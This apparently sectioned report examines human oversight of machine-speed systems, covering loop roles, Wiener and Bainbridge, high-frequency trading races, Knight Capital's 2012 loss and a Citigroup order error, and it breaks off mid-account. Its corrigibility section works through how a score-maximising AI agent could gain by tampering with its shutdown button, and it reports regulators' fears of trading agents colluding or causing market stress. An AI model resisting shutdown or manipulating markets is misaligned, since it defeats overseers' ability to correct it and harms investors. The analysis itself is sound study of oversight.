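# Human oversight as a bottleneck in trading, cyber defence, air defence and other machine-speed domains

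## How people supervise systems faster than themselves

Human oversight of automation means keeping a person able to watch, limit, stop or correct a machine that works by itself. This is fairly simple when the machine is slow, because the person can see trouble coming and has time to intervene. In some fields, called machine-speed domains, harm or loss can occur before a person could notice, decide and act. For example, a trading program can place thousands of orders, or a fault can spread through a power grid, before anyone on duty has read the first alarm.

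The people who run systems in these fields have mostly changed how they exercise control rather than given it up. They monitor actions instead of approving them, set limits in advance, or install devices that halt the system when a measurement crosses a threshold. People disagree about whether this still counts as control, and the dispute now extends to AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

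### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role by its place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. A program that pays suppliers for the owner of a small shop runs such a loop.

- **In the loop:** a person must approve an action before the system takes it. The program lists each invoice and waits, and no money moves until the owner taps "pay".
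- **On the loop,** also called supervisory control: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The program pays the day's invoices at six in the evening, and the owner can strike any of them off the list before then.
- **Out of the loop:** the system acts with no person able to intervene in time. The program pays each invoice by instant transfer on arrival, and the owner's phone buzzes when the money has gone.

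*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) places these roles on a continuum from manual control to full autonomy. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who became less optimistic about near-autonomous systems over decades of work with the US Army's Patriot missile system. The boundaries between the roles blur when people have little time to intervene. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and includes some weapons with a human on the loop because it considers their supervision so limited that they are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. Similarly, if the shop's program pays two seconds after an invoice arrives, the owner will never cancel a payment in practice, even though the cancel button is still there.

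### Four powers

The loop terms mostly describe whether a person can intervene before an action, but the shop owner has more controls than that. She can approve each payment, or stop the program with a kill switch, in this case by freezing the account. She can also set limits beforehand, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted suppliers, and correct errors afterwards by reclaiming money and repairing the software.

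A program that makes payments can run at full speed only if it doesn't wait for its owner to approve them. She could keep tapping "pay" without reading, but that is arguably worse than either slowing the program down or letting it pay without her. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers have control only if they can see what is happening, have enough time to consider it, and have both the authority and the practical ability to change it; otherwise their approval is mostly a formality.

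Writing in Military Times in March 2026, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, retold the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine often halted with error messages that explained little, and operators learned to press P to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. They did the same when a halt reflected a real malfunction. Six patients received overdoses and three died. The approval step failed because of the number of requests, not the machine's speed, which suggests that slowing a system down would not by itself make human approval effective. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the combination of speed and volume in AI agents, and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure goes unnoticed.

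The owner's other powers, which are setting limits, stopping the system and correcting harm afterwards, can still work at machine speed, but each has a condition. The owner decides on limits in advance, so they take none of her time when the system acts. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends letting AI agents do routine work without review inside a declared "envelope", while people keep their attention for high-stakes or ambiguous cases. But limits cover only what the person setting them thought to measure. Stopping requires a safe state, a condition in which the system does little or no harm and into which someone can put it at any moment. An aircraft in flight, unlike a payment program, has no such state. Correction works only if the harm can be undone, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that kill switches and rollbacks will always work on AI agents, partly because some of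 their actions are irreversible.

### What a late stop costs

The damage from a fault follows from simple arithmetic:

*loss = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act) + whatever continues after the stop*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault makes the shop's program pay the same £50 invoice twice a second, so the account loses £100 a second. The owner takes a minute to notice her phone, a minute and a half to work out that this is a fault and not a busy evening, and half a minute to log in and freeze the account. The freeze also blocks her genuine bills for a day, which costs £500 in late fees. Suppose instead that the bank's software freezes the account automatically once £1,000 has gone out within a minute.

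| | Owner | Automatic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 60 s | 10 s |
| Time to decide | 90 s | close to 0 |
| Time to act | 30 s | 0.1 s |
| Loss before the stop | £18,000 | £1,010 |
| Continues after the stop | £500 | £500 |
| Total | £18,500 | £1,510 |

If the fault runs ten times faster, the loss before the owner stops it rises to £180,000. With the automatic limit, the loss rises to only £1,100, because the limit's threshold is an amount of money, not a length of time. Training could perhaps halve the three minutes the owner takes, but she would still be much slower than the automatic limit.

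The limit has two drawbacks. If honest invoices exceed £1,000 in a minute, the software still freezes the account, and the owner pays £500 even though there was no fault. Lowering the threshold causes more of these false trips. The limit also misses slow faults. A leak of £1 a minute never trips it but takes £43,200 in a thirty-day month, more than twice what the fast fault cost the owner. Finding that leak would require a person to read the statements, or some other check.

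The formula also leaves out a ceiling, which is set by the resources the system has at its disposal. Gizmodo, reporting on Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), described the extreme military case, in which an autonomous weapon keeps engaging the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. The shop's equivalent is its bank balance, so the amount the owner keeps in the account is already a limit, whether or not she thinks of it as one.

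### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the worry about speed in *Science* in May 1960, before any of the systems that now raise it existed. Wiener (1960) conceded in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may sooner or later be able to understand any machine they build. But if they understand it only after it has finished its task, their criticism is ineffective "until long after it is relevant". This can happen even when the machine is much less intelligent than its owner, as when a driver hits a wall before his foot reaches the brake.

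Wiener's second point was that a working off switch is not enough, because people act on feedback, and someone who lacks the data does not know that it is time to use the switch. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but send back no sense of position, so he cannot stand. In the arithmetic above, this is a claim about the time to detect. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner is ruined by the delay between the action and the news of it, which can happen even in processes far slower than what is ordinarily called machine speed.

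Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. They must then rely entirely on limits set beforehand, and he did not think people were good at setting them. He suggested that a machine that learned to fight from war games might sacrifice national survival to win on points.

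Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He worked at IBM and had written its checkers program. Wiener had used this kind of program as his example of a machine that learns to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or derive from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He made the point more sharply in a line quoted by the newsletter Pessimists Archive, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man.

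This is a fair reply to the part of Wiener's article that compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. Samuel was entitled to ask where the will to dominate would come from. But the argument from speed doesn't depend on machines having a will. The shop's program can do exactly what its programmer wrote, thousands of times over, before the programmer learns that he wrote the wrong thing. Samuel also made an exception for infrequent malfunctions, which are a large part of the reason for having stop buttons. Pessimists Archive counts Wiener's prophecies as failures, which seems reasonable for machines ruling over people but much less so for the two time scales.

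### Bainbridge's ironies

Wiener took human slowness as given, but Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes it worse. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied process plants and included some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. This division of work increases each term in the time to stop.

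Operators can miss faults because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

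Operators make worse decisions because they have no current picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has not had that time. Manual skills also fade with disuse, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Yet operators have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

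Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer that decides faster and weighs more variables than they can. The person cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how useful that judgement is if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

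Her remedies depend on how much time operators have to respond. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. Where operators can leave a process alone for several minutes while they think, they can shut it down by hand. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not supply one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Where people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to work by methods and at a rate they could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

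The paper is a short review of other people's experiments and some plant experience, and it contains no accident statistics. One finding it cites counts against its argument. Operators left the work to the computer when loads were light but stepped in and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, so disengagement is not inevitable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Part of its evidence is self-reports from programmers and early studies of people writing with AI, so the extension is plausible but not yet well measured.

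### Correctable AI and its price

Everything so far assumes a machine that does not resist. A payment program will not hide the freeze button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what would happen if a system were capable enough to do so. They call an AI system corrigible, or correctable in plainer English, if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Their definition has four conditions:

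1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Present-day software mostly meets the first condition because it has no means of resisting. The difficulty arises with an agent that maximises a score and can foresee its own shutdown. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 points, shutdown is worth 0, and the programmers have an even chance of pressing the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 points on average. If tampering lowers the value of finishing the task to 9 points but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it is worth 8.1 on average, so the agent gains by tampering. If shutdown is worth 20 points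 instead, the agent gains by provoking the programmers into pressing the button. At exactly 10, both incentives vanish. Soares and colleagues prove the general version of this and explain why balancing the rewards doesn't solve the problem, since none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

Correctability is attractive because, as Wiener would have recognised, people who cannot be sure they have put the right purpose into a machine need to be able to change it later. The definition does not require a person to approve each action, so a correctable system could in principle be as fast as any other. In practice, a correction that arrives after the harm does little good, so people add pauses and checkpoints and slow the system to a pace they can follow. If each approval takes 30 seconds, an agent performing 1,000 actions a day spends more than eight hours a day waiting. A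 rival that drops the pauses gets those hours back, and where the faster party wins the trade or the customer, keeping the pauses means losing business.

Hudson (2025) writes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that earlier work had specified no goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. The paper proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance, which Hudson tested in simple grid worlds and, through prompts, on language models. If the method holds up in larger systems, it would address the incentive to resist correction, but it would not make human review faster.

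Traders, air defence crews, grid engineers and others have already faced pressure to let machines act faster than people can approve, though their machines would not resist being switched off. Once approval was impossible, which other powers over the machines did they keep? Did those powers work when they were needed? What made faster competitors keep them too? The answers bear on whether competition is likely to erode only human approval of what general-purpose AI does, or also people's power to correct it.

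## High-frequency trading and the race for speed

As recently as the 1990s, people handled most share trades. A customer who wanted to buy 1,000 shares on the New York Stock Exchange called a broker, whose colleague on the trading floor took the order to a specialist, the trader responsible for that stock. The specialist kept the list of waiting orders, matched buyers with sellers, and traded with his firm's money when one side was missing. Every trade went through him, and he could pause over one that looked odd.

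### From the floor to the matching engine

A computer called the matching engine now does the specialist's matching. It handles limit orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a stated price or better. Unmatched orders wait in the order book. The engine fills the orders with the best price first and, at equal prices, the oldest first. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes how a modern exchange processes messages. A gateway checks each message, and a sequencer merges the messages from all the gateways into one queue per stock. The engine then processes each queue one message at a time, even if many messages arrive at the same instant.

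The specialist's other job was market making, or standing ready to trade. By the late 2000s high-frequency trading firms had taken this over on most exchanges, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Customers mostly gained, because the spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices, narrowed. But Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to date from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds (millionths of a second).

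A market-making firm's software posts a price at which it will buy and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and it earns the difference when customers trade on both sides. It also monitors related prices, such as index futures in Chicago or the same share on another exchange. Whenever one of them moves, the software cancels its quotes and posts new ones.

The firm's staff see none of these steps before they happen. They choose the markets, write and test the pricing model, and decide how large a position the software may build. They also set automatic limits on its orders, which matter most when the software is faulty, as at Knight Capital in 2012. During the day they watch totals and can pull a strategy out of the market, as some firms did in the crash of 6 May 2010. So they are on the loop for the strategy as a whole, but out of the loop for any single order.

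### Why a small lead pays

Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £10.00 and sell 1,000 at £10.02, when the shares are worth about £10.01. It earns about a penny a share from ordinary customers, or £10 on a trade of 1,000 shares.

Then index futures jump in Chicago, and every firm's model now values the share at £10.05. The offer to sell at £10.02 is stale, so the market maker sends a cancellation while its rivals send orders to buy. If a rival's order reaches the engine first, the rival buys 1,000 shares for 3p less than each is worth, gaining £30 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping or picking off, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

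Nobody in this example had secret information. Even if five firms, including the market maker, saw the jump at the same moment and were equally fast, the engine would still have to put their messages in some order, and the market maker's cancellation would come first only one time in five. A firm that is reliably five microseconds ahead of the others collects the whole £30 every time.

The market maker recovers the loss from its other customers. It earns a penny a share on an ordinary trade, so it needs three of them to cover the loss from one sniped trade. If half its trades were sniped, it would have to widen the spread from 2p to 4p to break even.

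*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race for speed to the design of the market. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one by one, so the first trader to act on public news always profits. Using exchange data accurate to the millisecond, the paper shows that the prices of closely related assets, which normally move together, stop doing so over very short intervals. This gives the fastest traders a chance to buy or sell at outdated prices. The paper estimates that one such opportunity, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, is worth about $75 million a year.

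*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) points out that competition raises the speed a firm needs to capture the profit without removing the profit itself. In 2010, for example, a privately built $300 million cable, mentioned in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015), cut about three milliseconds from the round trip between Chicago and the New York area. Firms later moved to microwave links, put their algorithms onto hardware, and rented space beside the exchanges' computers. Each firm would be better off if all of them stopped spending on speed, but any firm that stopped alone would lose its races. The same applies to human approval. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, so a market maker that asked someone to confirm each cancellation would lose to every sniper.

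### Measuring the races

For years nobody could say how common these races were, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing in the order book and so is missing from an ordinary record of it. Aquilina and colleagues solved this problem by using the London Stock Exchange's message data, which also include the exchange's replies telling firms that they were too late. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain the data. They cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages on the shares of the FTSE 350, the 350 largest listed companies in Britain. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timestamped every message.

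They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same stock at the same price, on the same side and at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. For the 100 largest companies they found:

- about 537 races per stock per day, or roughly one a minute
- a winning margin of 5 to 10 microseconds in the most common case
- 22% of all trading volume inside races
- an average prize of only about £2 per race.

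The time differences are so small that in about 4% of races the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82% of the races. Of the quotes taken in races, these firms took about 80% but supplied only 42%, so much of the money passed from slower firms to a few fast ones.

Latency arbitrage cost investors about half a basis point (0.005%) of trading volume, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Without it, the cost of trading immediately would fall by an estimated 17%. Latency arbitrage is worth an estimated £60 million a year in the UK and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

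The London figures are reliable because they are based on nearly every message the exchange received and sent. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from a single exchange, and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It excludes futures, bonds and currencies. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a more recent study of Chicago futures data, found separate transactions a few microseconds apart and treats races as the leading explanation, but its public data do not include failed attempts, so they cannot show whether races were the cause.

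Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that half a basis point is too small to matter to anyone's pension. But it adds up to several billion dollars a year, which is enough to keep a handful of firms competing on speed and to make them resist changes to the rules.

### The 350-microsecond delay

IEX, an American trading venue, tried to reduce the advantage of speed by sending every incoming order through a coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. Bollerman, an IEX co-founder, wrote in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of* that this is about a thousandth of the time it takes to blink.

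The coil protects customers who let IEX peg the price of their orders to the going rate in the wider market. IEX's own computer receives other exchanges' prices without the delay, so in the example above it would move a pegged offer from £10.02 to £10.05 while the sniper's order was still in the coil. The coil does not change who wins a race between two outside traders, because it delays cancellations as well as purchases.

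When IEX applied to become a full stock exchange in 2015, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) called it "unfair, complex and opaque", according to CFA Institute's *IEX Exchange Application* (2015). NYSE also argued that IEX's 350-microsecond delay broke the rules on access to quotes and favoured IEX's own order-routing broker, which was exempt from it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved the application in June 2016. NYSE then proposed the same delay for one of its own smaller exchanges, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*. This suggests that its objection to IEX was partly commercial.

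IEX moved stocks onto its new exchange in alphabetical order, which gave researchers something close to an experiment, since a company's initial has little to do with how its shares trade. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) compared stocks before and after the move, and with stocks that had not yet moved. Trading costs fell on average. Prices also reflected market-wide information faster, according to Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality*, although Hu called the study only a first step. This kind of comparison ends when the last stock has moved, so it provides little evidence about what happens once traders have adapted.

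*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) summarises research suggesting that a delay on one exchange drives better-informed traders to its faster rivals. A slower exchange is also not always cheaper for investors. In one model the paper cites, extra speed widens the spread only when news arrives often relative to ordinary customers, because speed also helps market makers correct stale quotes.

Some exchanges go further than IEX and delay purchases but not cancellations. Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, introduced such a delay in 2019. The delay gives market makers a head start over snipers, but they can also use it to withdraw a quote when a genuine customer's order is already on its way, which makes the prices on the screen less dependable.

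### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough change, frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at the single price at which supply meets demand. The order of arrival within a batch would make no difference.

In the example, the market maker would now have until the end of the interval to cancel its stale offer. A rival's five-microsecond lead would help only if the news broke in the last five microseconds of the 100,000-microsecond interval, which would happen one time in 20,000. Even then, the snipers would have to outbid each other for the shares, which would push the price towards £10.05 and leave most of the £30 with the market maker.

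*Libra* (2019) gives a simple formula for how batching dilutes a lead. If the faster firm is ahead by a time *d*, batches last *L*, and firms in the same batch have equal chances, then

*slower firm's chance of winning = ½ × (L − d) / L*

A firm that is one millisecond behind its rival loses every race on a continuous exchange. If orders were processed in batches, it would win 25% of the time with two-millisecond batches, 33% with three-millisecond batches and 49.5% with 100-millisecond batches. With 100-millisecond batches, paying to save that millisecond would hardly be worthwhile.

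*Minimalist Market Design* observes that major exchanges have nevertheless not adopted the idea, although some have tried related ones. The firms that profit from races have good reason to oppose it, and so do exchanges that sell fast data feeds and space next to their computers. A new exchange offering batch auctions would struggle to attract traders, because they go where other traders already are. Regulators could make all exchanges switch at once. Budish, Cramton and Shim urged the US futures regulator to consider this, arguing that it would also make small flash crashes less likely. But regulators have not agreed on what, if anything, to do about the race.

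Neither reform would put a person back in the loop, because a tenth of a second is still shorter than human reaction time, let alone the time needed to think about a trade. The delay and the auctions reduce the reward for being faster than a rival machine, but the market still moves much faster than its supervisors can react.

### AI models and agents in trading

High-frequency trading software mostly follows rules that people wrote and tested, and regulators have been asking how far AI is changing this. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) reported that trading firms already used established AI techniques, such as decision trees, to improve the predictions their algorithms rely on, but that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used.

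The picture had changed only somewhat by late 2026. The Bank and the FCA published a survey in October, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives its figures for AI agents in financial firms, across all their uses and not just trading:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
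| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, said that fewer than one in ten surveyed firms expected agents to execute trades within a year, and that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and their answers were self-reported. Human traders gave a similar view in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), though they have an obvious interest in the answer.

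The dangers regulators fear from AI trading have mostly not happened yet. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders who rely on a few AI models with overlapping training data could react to news in the same way, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned of collusion that month, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The Bank had also raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The evidence for these dangers comes largely from theory and simulation. In Project Logos, for instance, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are studying AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated markets.

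Today's large language models are far too slow to compete in a ten-microsecond race. They are more likely to take over the slower decisions that people kept when they stopped approving orders, such as which strategy to run and how much to risk on it. In autumn 2026, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that most uses still involved limited autonomy but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026).

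Supervisors are already planning for less human approval. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden, 2026). In June she said that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do was unlikely to be realistic, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The Bank was by then exploring kill switches for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

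## Knight Capital and automatic limits inside trading firms

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, lost more than $460 million because for about 45 minutes its software sent share orders that no customer wanted. Knight handled around a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, for its customers and for itself. It had set a limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but staff had to remember the limit themselves, and exceeding it did not stop any orders. The most detailed account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

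### The eighth server

Knight sent many of its orders to the market through a router called SMARS, which split a customer's order (the parent) into smaller child orders for different exchanges. If a customer wanted 500 shares, for example, SMARS might send five child orders of 100 each. A counter tracked the shares bought so that the software would stop at 500.

The fault built up over nine years:

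1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function named Power Peg. It left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. This left Power Peg without a working counter, and nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.
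4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed.

On the morning of 1 August, some customers sent orders for pre-market trading. From about 8:01, these orders triggered automatic e-mails from an internal system that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these e-mails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

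After the open, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were filled but did not pass this on to SMARS. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

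In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

### Why the repair made things worse

Knight's technology staff searched for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC does not give their reasons, but the trouble had started on the first morning the new code was in use, and undoing the latest change is a common first response to a fault.

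In this case, the latest change had made the flagged orders safe. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag set after the new code was removed, so the flag activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

Staff could have disconnected SMARS first and looked for the cause afterwards. Some customers would have had to wait, but Knight would have stopped buying. Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect the system, and each minute staff spent on diagnosis cost it about $10 million on average.

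Knight's staff were on the loop, but the figures they were watching were late and partly inaccurate. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. Their main monitoring screen, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It did not display the limits, so staff had to memorise them. It also sent no automatic alerts and could not block orders.

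### The $2 million limit

Knight had given the 33 Account a limit of $2 million on its gross position, which adds together the shares bought and the shares sold short. The final positions show roughly how quickly the account passed it:

*($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second*

*$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds*

An automatic stop at the existing limit would therefore have triggered in about a second. The positions probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average rate the account would have reached the $2 million limit in about eight seconds.

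Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of its final position. At that rate, an automatic stop when the position reached $2 million would have limited the loss to about $140,000. If orders already on their way to the exchanges had carried the position to $25 million before the stop took effect, the loss would have been about $1.7 million. Nearly all of the $460 million loss therefore resulted from the time people took to detect the fault and decide what to do, the first two delays in the loss formula.

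An automatic stop at $2 million might have halted Knight on a normal busy day, because the 33 Account also held positions from ordinary business. The SEC suggested another check, comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it. That check would have caught the fault as soon as SMARS bought more than a customer had asked for, whatever the size of the account. The old counter had done much the same job, but it was part of the code that failed.

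Knight did have automatic stops elsewhere. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down by themselves when their losses passed a limit.

### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or with their own money. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011, a year before Knight's loss.

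| Part of the rule | What a broker must do | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Maintain controls on the risks of market access and keep a written description of them | An incomplete description, and no adequate procedures for installing code or handling incidents |
| (c), capital | Block orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a preset credit or capital limit | No firm-wide limit that could block orders |
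| (c), errors | Block orders outside set price or size limits, singly or over a short period, and apparent duplicates | Checks before SMARS, but not adequate ones between SMARS and the market |
| (c), regulation | Have controls designed to ensure compliance with other market regulations | Separate charges over short sales marked as ordinary ones |
| (e), review | Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS |
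| (e), certificate | Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight's compliance staff had concluded in 2011 that the firm satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked, a method that cannot reveal a missing control. Knight had a warning that October, when one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster drill after trading began on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

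Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5. When the SEC announced the penalty, its official Daniel Hawke said that brokers should ask what would happen if any component of their systems malfunctioned (SEC, 2013). This reading of the rule was broad enough to cover even how a firm installs software. Brokers had little warning of it. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, pointed out that the SEC had not issued formal guidance.

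### Where the checks sit

An order passes through several systems on its way to an exchange, and a check can catch only the errors that arise before it. Knight screened for bad orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for matching orders internally. The fault arose after all three. Firms and exchanges use five main kinds of control:

- **Order size and price.** These checks work at the screen where a trader enters an order and again just before the order leaves the firm. Knight had a price check on SMARS orders, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, which included the 212.
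- **Duplicates.** This check belongs near the exit, where software can compare what is leaving with what came in.
- **Capital thresholds.** These have to cover all of a firm's desks and routers together, because each may be within its own limit when the firm as a whole is not. They also need to count orders still waiting to trade, which Knight's position limits did not.
- **Kill switch.** A person or a program withdraws the firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones.
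- **Cancel on disconnect.** The exchange withdraws a firm's waiting orders if the connection drops. This protects a firm that can no longer reach its own quotes, but Knight was connected throughout.

European rules explicitly require a kill switch, which Rule 15c3-5 does not mention. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets detailed requirements for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Knight's staff could have used that information when trying to trace the positions in the 33 Account.

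In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, considered whether a firm needs a single button covering every kind of asset and client. It answered that the firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. Exchanges must also have a kill function under companion rules, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*. They use it when a member asks for help because it cannot delete its own orders, when erroneous duplicates fill the order book, or after a suspension.

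The kill function, as legally defined, cancels only orders that have not yet traded. At Knight, millions of orders traded during the 45 minutes, and cancelling the rest would have left the firm holding everything it had already bought. A kill switch that also blocked new orders would have ended the buying, but someone would still have had to decide to press it.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A mistake at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 tested a much fuller set of controls. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to hedge a client's trade. The tool the trader might have used to build the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly into the order system. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, and the system created an order for 58 million units of a share index priced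 at about $7,684 each, which made a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked one field that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system had replaced the index price with −1, and the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

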